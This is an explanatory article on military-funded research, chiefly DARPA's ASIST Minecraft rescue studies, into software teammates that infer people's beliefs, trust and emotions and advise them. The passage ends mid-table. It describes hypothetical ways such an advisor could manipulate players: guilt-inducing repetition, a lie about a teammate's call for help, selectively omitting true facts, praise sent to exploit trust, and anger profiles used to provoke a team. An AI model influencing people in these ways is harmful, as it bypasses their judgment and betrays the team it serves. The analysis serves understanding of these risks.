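# Military research on machine teammates that model people, and what it shows about manipulation

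## What a socially aware machine teammate is, and why armed forces fund one

A socially aware machine teammate is a software agent or robot that estimates what the people around it know, believe, intend and trust, and chooses its actions partly based on those estimates. Defense agencies, chiefly in the United States, have funded research on such machines since at least the late 2010s because they want machines that help a team as an attentive colleague would. The same estimates could also be used to manipulate the people on that team. This makes the method dual use, meaning that it can serve a helpful or a harmful purpose with little change.

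Much of the American work has used the video game Minecraft. In one exercise, three people search a partly collapsed building for victims. The medic diagnoses injuries, the engineer alone can see which structures may give way, and the transporter, the fastest of the three, carries a heartbeat sensor. A critically injured victim needs two players close by. Suppose the transporter, dressed in green, finds such a victim, puts down a marker block and runs on without telling the others. The marker appears on the team's shared map, but the medic is busy two rooms away and hasn't checked the map. The team's fourth member is a program that has no body in the game but has a log of every player's movements and markers. It sends one line of text: "Green, let your teammates know about the critical victim marker you recently placed."

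The game and the message are real, but the circumstances around the message are a reconstruction. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the roles and rules. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) lists the message among those that six different programs sent. Each program was an advisor, a software agent that watches a team and sends it messages but does none of the task itself. An intervention is any action, including sending such a message, by which a machine tries to change what a teammate does. The advisors had no access to the true locations of victims or dangerous rooms, so they could not direct the medic to the right door. Most of what they could add came from tracking the players.

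The exercise was the third experiment of ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage technology for the Pentagon. According to *TRIBE* (2026), a later analysis of what the players said to one another, each team played two 17-minute missions with one of the six advisors, a human advisor, or no advisor.

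### Knowing what someone else does not know

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists test for it in young children with a story about two friends, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it while she is away. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To pass, a child must point to the basket, where Sally thinks the marble is, even though the child knows it has been moved. Children traditionally pass at about four, according to *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, an article by researchers at the University of Central Florida. In a harder version, a girl called Grace watches the whole episode, and the child has to say what Grace thinks Sally thinks.

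*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) used a version of the rescue game in which one player held a false belief, like Sally in the Sally-Anne test. Every player received a legend for the numbered marker blocks. For two players, marker 1 meant an empty room and marker 2 meant a room with ordinary victims. The third player's legend swapped the two, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ. Acting sensibly on a false belief, that player would walk into empty rooms and pass by people who needed help. The software had to infer which player had the swapped legend from what each player could see and which marker they then put down.

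Soares and colleagues note that theory of mind, in its original sense, includes recognizing that others have minds at all. Their program assumes that people have minds and estimates only what their mental states are. Researchers in this literature can therefore use the term "machine theory of mind" without claiming that software understands people. A plainer term is social modeling, which means building and updating an estimate of a person's mental state, including the person's trust in the machine.

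In its 2019 call for proposals, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, DARPA asked for software that infers what people believe, "correctly or not", about their situation. It also asked for a profile of each teammate's expertise, limitations, effective roles and common behaviors, and it allowed proposals to include non-invasive sensors of physiological state. In the experiment with the six advisors, players first filled in surveys on their gaming experience and sense of direction and took a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, and some of the advisors used the results.

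One use for a machine teammate that models people is to repair a team's shared mental model, the overlapping knowledge of the task and of each other that lets team members anticipate one another. An engineer clearing a corridor and a medic heading for a set of coordinates can each be doing their job well and still fail to meet at the victim who needs them both. Slides from a 2021 presentation at the National Academies, the US bodies that advise the government on science, describe the intended loop, in which the agent learns the team's shared model from data, infers where it is missing or misaligned, and intervenes. The slides call the sensing a "hard problem" because much of what matters is hidden and differs from one member to the next.

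### Trust, and whether the machine deserves it

A correct message helps only if someone acts on it, so trust is a large part of this research. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A player who could check every claim without effort, or who would lose nothing if a claim were wrong, would not need to trust anything.

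Lee and See describe a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behavior, in which trust is an attitude and relying on the machine is a behavior. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or may follow advice that he or she doubts because there is no time to find anything better. A high rate of compliance, which means doing what the machine recommends, is therefore weak evidence of trust.

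Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of the machine's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also describe trust as having poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Suppose an advisor is right about marker blocks 95 percent of the time and about players' intentions 60 percent of the time, and a player trusts both kinds of message to the same moderate degree. That player undertrusts the messages about blocks and overtrusts those about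 intentions, but looks well calibrated on average.

Not all research projects aim to calibrate trust. Slides in the archive of NDIA, an American defense-industry association, describe another Minecraft rescue study whose stated goal was to identify the factors that increase "adherence to guidance". Designers who want calibrated trust need to know those factors too. But a factor that raises adherence to all guidance leads people to follow bad advice more often as well as good, without making them better at telling the two apart.

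### Informing, persuading, manipulating, deceiving

Suppose an advisor's software favors sending the transporter back to the medic. It could inform the player that nine stabilized victims are waiting for transport, which is close to a message that one of the real advisors sent. It could persuade the player by adding that the transporter should go now because time is short and no teammate moves as fast, a reason the player can weigh and reject. If it has profiled the player as someone who hates to let others down, it could manipulate the player by repeating every thirty seconds that the others are waiting, which is true but works through guilt. Finally, it could deceive the player by reporting that the medic has called for help when she has not.

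Persuasion, the broadest of these terms, means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fairly or unfairly, so it includes the guilt-inducing message and the lie. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and it is one of several means of manipulation.

Philosophers agree on many clear cases of manipulation but not on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, each of which has trouble with cases that the others handle easily. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often because it stays hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are hard to overlook and most people call them manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery that induces a false belief, a misplaced emotion or misdirected attention, which also leaves out nagging. The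 third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but leaves out hidden tricks. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that the concept has no sharp boundary, only better and worse examples.

Praise lies close to that boundary, and the question matters in practice because about 30 percent of the messages that Williams and colleagues classified were motivational. One of them, quoted by Bendell and colleagues, read: "Compared with other teams you are doing better than average". Whether it is manipulation to say this to make people try harder depends on when the software sends it. If the comparison is true, and the software would not have sent it to a team below average, the players have learned something about their performance. If the software sends it to any team because teams tend to work harder afterwards, it is using the players' trust in the advisor to get more effort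 from them, whether or not the comparison is true.

From here on, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it. By this definition, the second kind of praise is manipulation and the first is not. Other cases are less clear. The most common motivational message in the experiment, "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", gives players no information, but they can recognize it as encouragement and ignore it, so calling it manipulation would stretch the word. Legal definitions set different boundaries.

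The definition of manipulation concerns how an influence works, so it can apply to software that has no intentions. Some philosophers would disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions, including the view that a system manipulates when its designer took too little care to prevent it. Deception is harder to apply to software because it requires a purpose. For a machine, "on purpose" can only mean that the system selected a message because the resulting false belief served its objective, or that a person built or instructed it to create that belief.

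A program can also manipulate people with true statements, by choosing which ones to send. An advisor that estimates what each player does not know can use those estimates to inform them, as it did with the message to Green. A differently designed program could use the same estimates to decide what to leave out, and no player could catch it in a lie because everything it sent would be true.

### Why armed forces pay for this

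When DARPA launched ASIST, it said in *Using AI to Build Better Human-Machine Teams* (2019) that AI's inability to represent and model human partners was the "single biggest challenge preventing effective human-machine teaming". Joshua Elliott, the program's manager, argued that people infer what they cannot observe, such as a colleague's beliefs and goals, and use those inferences to predict what the colleague will do or need. A machine that cannot do this can carry out an instruction, but it cannot tell when the instruction is based on a mistake or when help would come at a bad moment.

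The argument is sensible, but the ranking was asserted without evidence and predates today's conversational language models. Machines also fail as teammates in ways that modeling their human partners would not fix. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research center, cites aircraft accidents in which autopilots wrongly estimated the aircraft's orientation.

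The Australian article bases a different case for modeling others on game theory, the mathematics of decisions among agents whose choices affect one another. Most AI systems treat anything they did not cause as chance. Such a system will treat an enemy's maneuver as noise and fail to counter it, and it will misjudge a teammate's plan for the same reason. The article therefore proposes that machines estimate the intent, morale, vulnerabilities and situational awareness of both friendly forces and adversaries, and ideally "align with, or exploit" them. Presumably they would align with friends and exploit enemies, but they would estimate the same traits in both. British, American and Canadian defense plans also include human-machine teams.

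Besides DARPA, two other US funders matter. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) runs a ten-year program called STRONG, from fiscal year 2019 to 2029, to lay the foundations for teams of humans and intelligent agents. The laboratory is interested in people modeling machines as well as machines modeling people. One strand of its related work on human-autonomy teaming, listed in its *Understanding and Quantifying Human-Autonomy Shared Situational Awareness*, aims to enable soldiers to predict the AI.

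The Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) manages basic research for the Air Force and Space Force. Its *Trust and Influence* portfolio has two goals. The first is to understand how people establish, maintain and repair trust in humans and machines, so that mixed teams can work with properly calibrated trust. The second is to advance the science of social influence. An earlier AFOSR description gave the second goal as learning how "we might shape the behaviors, attitudes and beliefs of others". That description concerned extremists and failing states, so "others" most likely meant people outside the American forces. Still, the same office was funding research on both warranted trust and influence, and findings about what influences people are not limited to one side.

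Funding for basic research is poor evidence that a military has fielded anything. DARPA expected ASIST to qualify as fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, rather than product development or production. It ruled out proposals for agents that perform services in the physical world. Fouse, a researcher on the program, said in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "was a bit limited".

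The barrier between research and military use is low in places, however. The same DARPA call allowed the government to award a follow-on production contract to some participants who completed a prototype, and AFOSR's *Broad Agency Announcement* lists the transition of results to Air Force and Space Force needs as one of the office's tasks. Open data lets methods spread even further. *TRIBE* used data from ASIST's public archive, which anyone may use, including for purposes DARPA did not choose.

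The funder's purpose does not determine what a method will do, so each program and experiment has to be judged separately, partly by what the machine infers about people and how well it does so. A program that estimates who feels guilty easily has more power over a team than one that estimates who has seen a marker.

Researchers often represent a machine teammate's choices as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation, such as a person's trust, cannot be seen and must be estimated. Every POMDP includes a reward, the quantity the machine is designed to maximize. The reward determines whether the machine scores higher by making the person's trust accurate or merely by making it high.

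In the rescue experiment, the advisors attached explanations to their interventions, including the mental states they had attributed to the players. Williams and colleagues call these explanations "covert". The researchers could read them afterwards to check the advisors' influence, but the players saw only the message on the screen.

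## Reading a player's knowledge and plans: the first two DARPA ASIST studies

Before any ASIST advisor sent a player a message, DARPA ran two experiments in which the software only watched. The programs had to infer what players knew and predict what they would do next, and evaluators compared the programs' answers with those of people who watched the same games. A program has to judge correctly what a player knows, whether it is trying to avoid telling her things she already knows or to exploit what she doesn't know.

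### The program and its testbed

ASIST ran from 2019 to 2024. In slides for *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) count 320 people from 31 organizations in the program. Six groups of computer scientists each built an agent, and six groups of social scientists supplied theories of teamwork and small programs that measured it. A separate group, mainly from Arizona State University and the research company Aptima, designed the experiments and scored the results. In slides from July 2021, DARPA planned to start with agents that only observe, then let them advise, and finally try them on new missions in teams with a non-human member.

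DARPA's goal was for more than 75 percent of users to use the agent and report trusting it in the advising phase, and more than 95 percent in the last phase. A separate target was for the agent to match a human coach's accuracy. The two targets were not linked, so an agent that people trusted more than it deserved would have scored better on trust than one whose users doubted it when they had reason to. The slides also listed possible military uses, including search and rescue, training, cyber teams, "force application" and information operations (the military term for influencing or disrupting what others know and decide).

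The main advantage of the testbed, a modified version of Minecraft, was that the experimenters controlled what each player had learned before the game. They could therefore check a program's inference about a player's beliefs against what the player had been taught, whereas nobody outside a laboratory has a reliable record of what a colleague believes. The check was imperfect, because some players worked out things during the game that they had not been taught.

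### From a skipped room to an estimate of knowledge

Most of the agents used some form of Bayesian inference, which revises a probability as evidence comes in. A signal from the first study gives a simple example. When a player reached a door, the word "beep" appeared on the screen if the room held only low-risk victims, and "beep beep" if it held at least one high-risk victim. High-risk victims were worth three times as many points but died five minutes into the mission. So early in the game, a player who understood the signal had good reason to walk past a single beep, while one who didn't would more often look inside.

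The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the study. Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.5 that the player knows what the beep means. A player who knows skips a single-beep room with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't know skips it with probability 0.3. The player skips a room. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of a skip under it, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

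P(knows | one skip) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

After a second skip, the same calculation gives 0.88. The program can also use this estimate to predict whether the player will skip a third such room. The chance is 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74, up from 0.55 before the first observation. If the player enters the third room instead, the program lowers its estimate that the player knows the signal from 0.88 to 0.67.

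The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to get right. The values 0.8 and 0.3 make sense only in the first five minutes, because a player who knows the signal has no reason to skip low-risk victims once the others are dead. The calculation also treats the two skips as independent evidence. If the player skipped both rooms because they were off the planned route, the skips don't justify the program's higher confidence. Finally, the calculation considers only two possibilities. A player who mistook the beep for a danger warning would skip rooms just as reliably, so the program would classify that player as understanding the signal, and an advisor using this estimate would not correct the misunderstanding.

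### How the agents made their inferences

One way to get the likelihoods is inverse planning. For each mental state under consideration, the program plans the mission as a person in that state would and checks how well the plan matches what the player did. Yang, Anderson and colleagues (2021) show in *Inferring Knowledge from Behavior in Search-and-rescue Tasks* that this takes a lot of computation, because the number of paths to consider for each mental state grows exponentially. Ten rooms can be visited in more than 3.6 million orders. They made the problem manageable by simplifying the task and assuming that players plan only a short way ahead.

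Dynamic Object Language Labs (DOLL) and its partner MIT built their ASIST agent partly on inverse planning. According to Freeman and colleagues, the agent also learned each player's capabilities, such as speed, and composed a story of the mission for each team member that explained past actions and predicted later ones. Capability matters because a slow player may skip a distant room to save time, whatever they know about it. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, says the project's wider aim is software that supports people by estimating their strengths and noticing changes in their mental load and emotional state. Tracking mental load and emotional state would help a coach choose a good moment to speak, but it would also help a manipulator find the moment when a person is least able to weigh a message.

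The University of Arizona used a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a diagram of probabilities linking hidden states to visible events and to their own values a moment earlier. Soares and colleagues, whose test with swapped marker legends came up earlier, describe theirs in detail. It updates once a second and tracks four hidden things:

- which legend each player received
- which of the three players has the swapped legend
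- which meaning the team as a whole has adopted
- whether each player has just noticed a victim

The network assumes that a player notices every victim on the screen and remembers it for about five seconds. The marker the player places next depends on whether the player remembers a victim, on that player's legend and on the meaning the team has adopted for the marker. Soares and colleagues estimated the strength of these links from recorded games. During a game, the program keeps 5,000 sampled versions of what the players may have noticed and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence.

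In one recorded game, player 1 put down a marker 2 near victims about three minutes in, as the majority legend prescribed. With little other evidence, the program attributed the choice to a team agreement, and its estimate of player 1's own legend became less accurate. Player 1's later markers corrected the mistake. Meanwhile, player 3's markers fitted the swapped legend, and the program soon identified player 3 as the one with the false belief. In another game, the program failed because a player had used marker 2 for rooms with rubble to clear. No victims were nearby, so the markers seemed to fit the swapped legend, in which 2 means an empty room.

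The University of Southern California represented each player as a recursive POMDP. The model of the medic includes the medic's own model of the engineer, who is in turn modeling others. The software behind this approach, PsychSim, predates ASIST by more than a decade. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, used it in two steps. First the program receives a list of profiles, each a reward function describing what a certain type of player cares about, such as searching, treating victims or calling for backup. After every action *a*, it updates its belief *b* in each profile *m* by the rule from the beep example:

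b′(m) ∝ P(a | m) × b(m)

In the second step, the method looks for the reward weights that best explain each player's actions, given what that player probably believed about the others. Wu and colleagues tested this only on two simulated players, so the true rewards were known. The method recovered rewards close to the true ones when the list held profiles near the players' real goals, but it failed to settle on an answer when the list included profiles with the opposite goals.

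*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) describes a Carnegie Mellon University model with three modules. The belief module keeps a map of what the player has seen, which becomes less certain over time. The desire module estimates where the player wants to go, and the action module computes a route there. The belief and action modules follow fixed rules, and only the desire module is a neural network. The recordings show where players went but not what they intended at each moment, so the researchers generated artificial examples by picking a goal and having the route-finder produce the next move. They used these examples to train a second network to infer goals from moves, used that network to label the human recordings, and trained the desire module on those labels.

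This program predicted a player's next destination with 73 percent accuracy. The researchers then made the network organize its internal calculations around ten concepts that people can read, such as "critical victim in field of view" and a player not knowing what the beep means. Accuracy rose to 84 percent. When they removed the concepts for what players had learned beforehand, accuracy fell to 69 percent, lower than the original network's. The improvement therefore depended on labels from the experimenters, which a real search team wouldn't supply. The readable concepts are still useful in practice, because if a prediction depends mostly on the player not understanding the beep, an advisor can explain it, and a person reviewing the advice can see why it was sent.

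The other two groups were the company SIFT and Charles River Analytics. SIFT generated many candidate explanations of what players had done and weighed them against one another. Charles River Analytics used probabilistic programs to recognize goals and mental states, along with a "Strategic Coach" meant to choose interventions based on principles from interactive storytelling.

Like the beep example, several of these methods can only choose among possibilities that somebody listed beforehand. Arizona's program was given the fact that exactly one player had the swapped legend, which no real team would provide. MIT AeroAstro reports the same limit in an assistant, partly funded by ASIST, that infers beliefs from a given set of possibilities. *ToMCAT* (2025) notes that PsychSim's exact updating can also require too much computation as teammates are added. Its own method instead learns a range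 of team behaviors from data.

*MindZero* (2026) trains a language model that also takes in images to produce a set of possible mental states and their probabilities directly, without calculating how likely each action would be under each state. This removes much of the computation and the need for a fixed list, but it also removes the intermediate numbers a reviewer could use to find the bad assumption in the beep example. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) apply belief inference outside Minecraft. Their robot, first simulated and then physical, estimates what a human teammate knows about the state of a household and uses the estimate to decide how to help.

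### Study 1: one player at a time

In *Topics in Cognitive Science*, Huang and colleagues (2023) report the first test. Fifty-seven people each played three ten-minute missions alone. The building held 24 low-risk victims, worth 10 points and taking 7.5 seconds each to treat, and 10 high-risk victims, worth 30 points and taking 15 seconds each. A third of the players learned both the meaning of the beeps and the trade-off between points and treatment time, a third learned only the trade-off, and a third learned neither. The training affected play, with average scores of 398, 366 and 342 respectively.

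Three graduate students served as the human comparison. They had worked on the project for more than six months, knew the three training conditions and had played the game, but did not know which training each player had received. They watched screen recordings, which they could pause but not replay. At four points in each mission they guessed the player's training condition, and whenever a victim came into view they predicted whether the player would rescue it next.

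The observers named the right condition 61.7 percent of the time, against about 33 percent for guessing. Three agents scored between 64 and 80 percent, with Arizona's Bayesian network at the top and Carnegie Mellon's modular program at about 75. When predicting the next rescue, the observers were right about 67 percent of the time and the agents 70 to 96 percent, with Arizona's program again scoring highest. The 96 percent should be compared with what a program could score by always giving the same answer, which depends on how often players rescue a victim they have just seen.

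Some of the observers' mistakes came from believing what the players said. During pauses, the experimenter asked players which type of victim they would save next. One answered "yellow", the color of the high-risk victims, and then saved a green one. Some players explained afterwards that a victim they passed by might be hard to find again. An observer who believed the stated plan would get this wrong, while a program that mainly tracked behavior would not. The task was also fast and tiring, with more than 10,000 rescue predictions in all, and any victim an observer overlooked counted as an error. Shorter clips may not solve the problem. Li, Zheng and colleagues gave observers a similar task in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks*, and Huang and colleagues report that novices found even ten selected decision points hard.

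### Study 2: teams with conflicting information

The second study put 192 people into 64 teams of three. Each team played two 15-minute missions and could talk throughout. Players chose their own roles and could change them. Rescuing a critically injured victim required all three players, and some rooms had hidden plates that froze anyone who stepped on them until a medic came.

The experimenters gave teammates different information in two ways. Each player's map showed one part of the building that was on everyone's map and another that was only on theirs, and left a third part blank. One player in each team also had the swapped marker legend. All six agents then answered the same four questions about 24 missions that their developers had not been allowed to use for training.

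| Question | When asked | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| What will the team's final score be? | Three times per mission | Zero on the scale used |
| Which map did each player receive? | Three times per mission | 1 in 6 |
| Which player has the swapped legend? | Three times per mission | 1 in 3 |
| Will the player with the swapped legend enter a marked room? | At each such event | 1 in 2 |

The last question is a Sally-Anne test set in a game. Suppose Green searches a room, finds nobody and leaves a marker 1, meaning "no victim here". Red, who has the swapped legend, reads the same marker as "regular victims here" and may go in. To predict Red's move, a program has to use Red's mistaken reading. If it uses what Green meant or what the room contains, it will predict that Red walks past.

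All the agents beat chance, but the human observers outperformed every agent on all four measures. On average, people exceeded the guessing rate by 0.47 and the agents by 0.35. No agent was consistently best. The agents came closest to people in predicting the final score and in telling which map a player had, and fell further behind on false beliefs and the actions that follow from them. That gap matters because the kind of advisor ASIST wanted is supposed to correct false beliefs.

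The agents' estimates of the score and the legends improved as a mission went on. Their estimates of the maps didn't reliably improve, probably because players often ignored the maps. If a player's knowledge doesn't affect what the player does, a program that watches behavior has little evidence of that knowledge.

### Why the agents won once and lost once

Neither study gave the human observers and the software agents the same information. In the first, the agents had timestamped event logs and survey answers, and the observers had only video. DARPA's slides overstate the result by describing those agents as inferring mental states from observable behavior alone, because Huang and colleagues list survey data among the inputs. In the second study, the agents again worked from the testbed's data, but the observers saw all three players' screens and positions and heard them talk.

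Teammates' conversation may reveal more than one player's answers to an experimenter. A player who says "I'm putting a two here, there are victims" reveals the legend. The Arizona model that Soares and colleagues published did not use speech, but they expected that adding it would help. Actions also have more possible causes in team play. A lone player who skips a room is probably following a preference or a belief, whereas a team member may skip it because a teammate asked for help.

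Study 1 also let developers choose which mental states and actions their agents would infer, and only three of the six agents covered both tasks the observers did. The developers reported their agents' accuracy themselves, in one case without naming the method. Study 2 required all six agents to answer the same questions about games held back for testing. It is therefore better evidence of how the agents compared with people, while Study 1 mostly shows what some agents could do on a task that suited them.

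Even the second result is less firm than a ranking suggests, because the human standard came from only three observers, and from two on the Sally-Anne measure. Soares and colleagues compared their program with human observers on the swapped legends in 12 missions. The program was right in five (0.41) and the people in four (0.33, the guessing rate). The program averaged 0.65 on 52 other missions, but nobody had annotated those for comparison. The human lead could therefore depend on which missions the observers saw and how the scorers treated their disagreements.

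The errors also affect how much players should trust an advisor built on these inferences. The best Study 1 result for inferring a player's training was 80 percent accuracy, which means one inference in five was wrong. If an advisor gave its estimate along with its message, players could discount the message. The ASIST advisors that followed mostly sent the message alone, and the accuracy measured here does not show how they affected teams.

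### Predicting teams from the data they left behind

Later researchers used the recordings for work that involves less theory of mind. *Multi-Timescale Modeling of Human Behavior*, by Basavaraj, Pyarelal and the Army Research Laboratory's Carter (2022), used games from Study 3, the experiment with the six advisors. Their neural network used two minutes of a player's behavior to predict the next 30 seconds, choosing among labels such as searching a room, carrying a victim or standing still. It was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always predicting the most common activity, walking the corridors. The network does not represent what a player believes, so it could help a program decide when to interrupt a player but not what to say.

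Each two-minute stretch overlapped the next by 90 seconds, but the researchers treated them as independent. If neighboring stretches were split between the training and test sets, the accuracy for a new player would be lower than reported.

*Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) uses only transcripts of what 111 Study 3 teams said during 222 missions, not the game logs. The software grouped words that tend to occur together into 12 topics, described each transcript as a mixture of those topics, and sorted the transcripts into eight groups with similar mixtures. From the first tenth of a transcript, it correctly predicted the whole transcript's group 47 percent of the time. *TRIBE*, the fuller version from 2026, reports accuracies of 76 percent from the first three tenths and 90 percent from the first half.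 Always guessing the largest group would be right 15.8 percent of the time.

These percentages measure how well part of a conversation matches the category of the whole, not how well it predicts success. Half a transcript already contains half of what determined the category, and the early predictions were tested on the same missions used to build the groups. Teams in the best group averaged 635 points and those in the worst 421, but group membership explained only 18.5 percent of the variation in scores, or 25.4 percent with a better choice of statistical methods. In Study 4, a bomb-disposal game in which teams could talk only while planning, group membership explained 44.3 percent.

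*TRIBE* describes its method as task-independent, but the software builds new topics and groups for each dataset. Only the procedure carries over, and a version trained on rescue teams might reveal little about a different kind of team. On a logic puzzle, the groups explained 14.8 percent of the variation, and on a set of 28 survival-planning discussions, the result was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried the language model Llama 3.3, which labeled the lowest-scoring group "Good Communication". That model was already old in 2026, and *TRIBE* leaves open whether stronger ones would do better.

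The 2025 version covers intervention as well as prediction. Before play, the experimenters had scored teams on traits such as anger and anxiety, and teams with higher anger scores tended to perform worse. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues propose that an agent identify a struggling team after a tenth of the mission, consult the trait scores to decide whether to intervene, and check again at 30, 50 and 70 percent. They don't specify how an anger score should change the decision. A coach might use it to choose a calmer tone, but someone who wanted the team to fail could use it to decide whom to provoke.

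Later users do not need to reproduce the conditions under which ASIST collected this data. Participants in Study 1 consented to the public release of their data and played in a testbed that recorded every move. The 2025 and 2026 method needs a transcript with scores for training, but after that it needs only people talking, so it can sort a team without the team's knowledge. The people who built these tools also worked on more than cooperation. In *Thoughts on Five Years at ICT* (2025), Gurney, a coauthor of both transcript papers, writes that theory of mind lets people "explain, predict, and sometimes manipulate behavior", and describes moving from ASIST to a program that exploited the biases of computer intruders.

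## Giving advice to teams: the later ASIST studies

In the last two ASIST experiments, the programs could act on what they inferred about players. Study 3 assigned six AI advisors to teams of three in the collapsed-building game, and Study 4 assigned two advisors to teams that disposed of bombs. The accuracy figures from the first two studies did not show whether a team would do better with such an advisor than without one, because a program can infer a player's beliefs correctly and still send a useless message.

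### What the six advisors knew

*Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) reports that Study 3 involved 113 teams. Fifteen teams played without an advisor, 14 had a human advisor, and each of the six programs advised a different 14. The players could talk throughout on a video call, so no team depended on its advisor to pass on information.

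Each program received a record of every player's actions and field of view, and could send text to any or all of the three players. The human advisor watched a video feed, which Williams and colleagues consider equivalent to the programs' data. The programs also received the players' scores on tests taken before the game. The University of Southern California's advisor had scores for each player's anger and anxiety. Software from other research groups gave it live estimates of how much the players trusted their teammates and of who was emerging as a leader. The leadership estimates were based partly on audio of the players' speech.

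*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes how that advisor turned its inputs into messages. The advisor's POMDP treated five aspects of teamwork as hidden, including coordination, motivation and the handling of stress. A high anxiety score for one player lowered the advisor's estimate of how well the whole team would handle stress. The advisor then chose among seven kinds of message and could send each kind once per mission. For example, it could congratulate a player for moving a victim to the treatment area or point out that someone had ignored a teammate's requests.

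The program's reward rose with its estimate of the quality of teamwork and did not depend on the team's score or the accuracy of anyone's trust. The designers set the strengths of the model's links by hand, using what they call "significant guesswork". They also built in the assumption that messages improve teamwork, because otherwise sending them would not have raised the reward. Since that assumption was fixed, the program could not learn from a game that a message had been useless.

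### Scores with and without an advisor

Teams with a human advisor did not perform significantly better than teams with no advisor, which Pynadath and colleagues call surprising. Teams advised by Pynadath and colleagues' own program had the lowest mission scores and were the worst at finishing tasks they had started. The researchers describe these comparisons in words and don't give average scores for the eight groups. They point out that the teams their program advised had scored lower on game skill before the missions, that the program sent the fewest messages of any advisor, and that it had no model of the task.

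With 14 or 15 teams in a group, the study could reliably detect only a large effect. By a standard power calculation, an advisor would have to raise scores by about one standard deviation, very roughly 150 points in this game. *TRIBE* sorted the teams' conversations into groups, and the best and worst of these were only 214 points apart. The result doesn't show that advice was worthless, because the study would probably have missed the effect of a human advisor who added 50 points to a typical score in the 500s.

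The average may also hide opposite effects. Bendell and colleagues report that AI advisors had a strong positive effect on teams that tests before the game had rated as low potential, improving their results across the mission measures. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), a later article by the same University of Central Florida group, cites that research for the claim that an advisor without enough social intelligence can hinder a team. Both could be true if the advisors helped weak teams and hindered strong ones. But the comparison rests on few teams. If the 15 teams without an advisor were spread evenly over the group's four combinations of high and low potential, each combination would have fewer than four teams.

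The eight groups may not have been equally good at the start. *TRIBE* found the three best patterns of conversation in 16 of the 28 missions without an advisor, but in only nine of the 28 with the Southern California program. It attributes the difference to an uneven allocation of teams. However, it judged the teams by what they said during the missions, after the advisors had started sending messages, so the advisors could have caused part of the difference. The Southern California teams did have low game-skill scores before the missions, which supports the allocation explanation for them.

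*TRIBE* also tracked how teams moved from one pattern of conversation to another. Teams with a human advisor moved much as teams with no advisor did (p = 0.31), while teams with each of the six programs moved differently. The programs therefore seem to have changed how people talked to one another without a clear gain in score. Teams moved to a better pattern after 32.5 percent of the Southern California program's messages and to a worse one after 20 percent. For the other five programs, moves to a worse pattern were slightly more common. The Southern California result rests on only 80 messages, and teams that start in poor patterns have more room to improve.

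Many players gave no sign of having noticed the advice. For *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game* (2023), Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues listened to the 13 teams that worked with their program. Players acknowledged 14 of 38 reminders about the mission's progress, 8 of 38 messages about requests or inactivity, and none of the congratulations.

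The program also misinterpreted the players. It treated a marker block as a request, such as to treat the victim in a room, but players sometimes placed blocks only as reminders to themselves. In one mission, the program suggested that someone help Red with outstanding requests, but Red didn't know of any when asked. In another, a teammate who got the same kind of message asked Red, who named a victim and its location, and the teammate treated the victim. In a third, there was no request because Red had forgotten to pick up a marker, but the conversation cleared up a misunderstanding that the leftover marker would have caused. A message based on a wrong inference can help by getting people to talk, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the program interpreted the players correctly.

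### Which messages went with higher scores

According to Bendell and colleagues, the programs sent 2,067 messages in all. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) looked at three types of message in each team's second mission and correlated each type's share of the team's messages with the team's results.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score | Correlation with critical victims evacuated |
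|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation ("Great job adapting your behavior!") | 30.2% | −0.241 | −0.261 |
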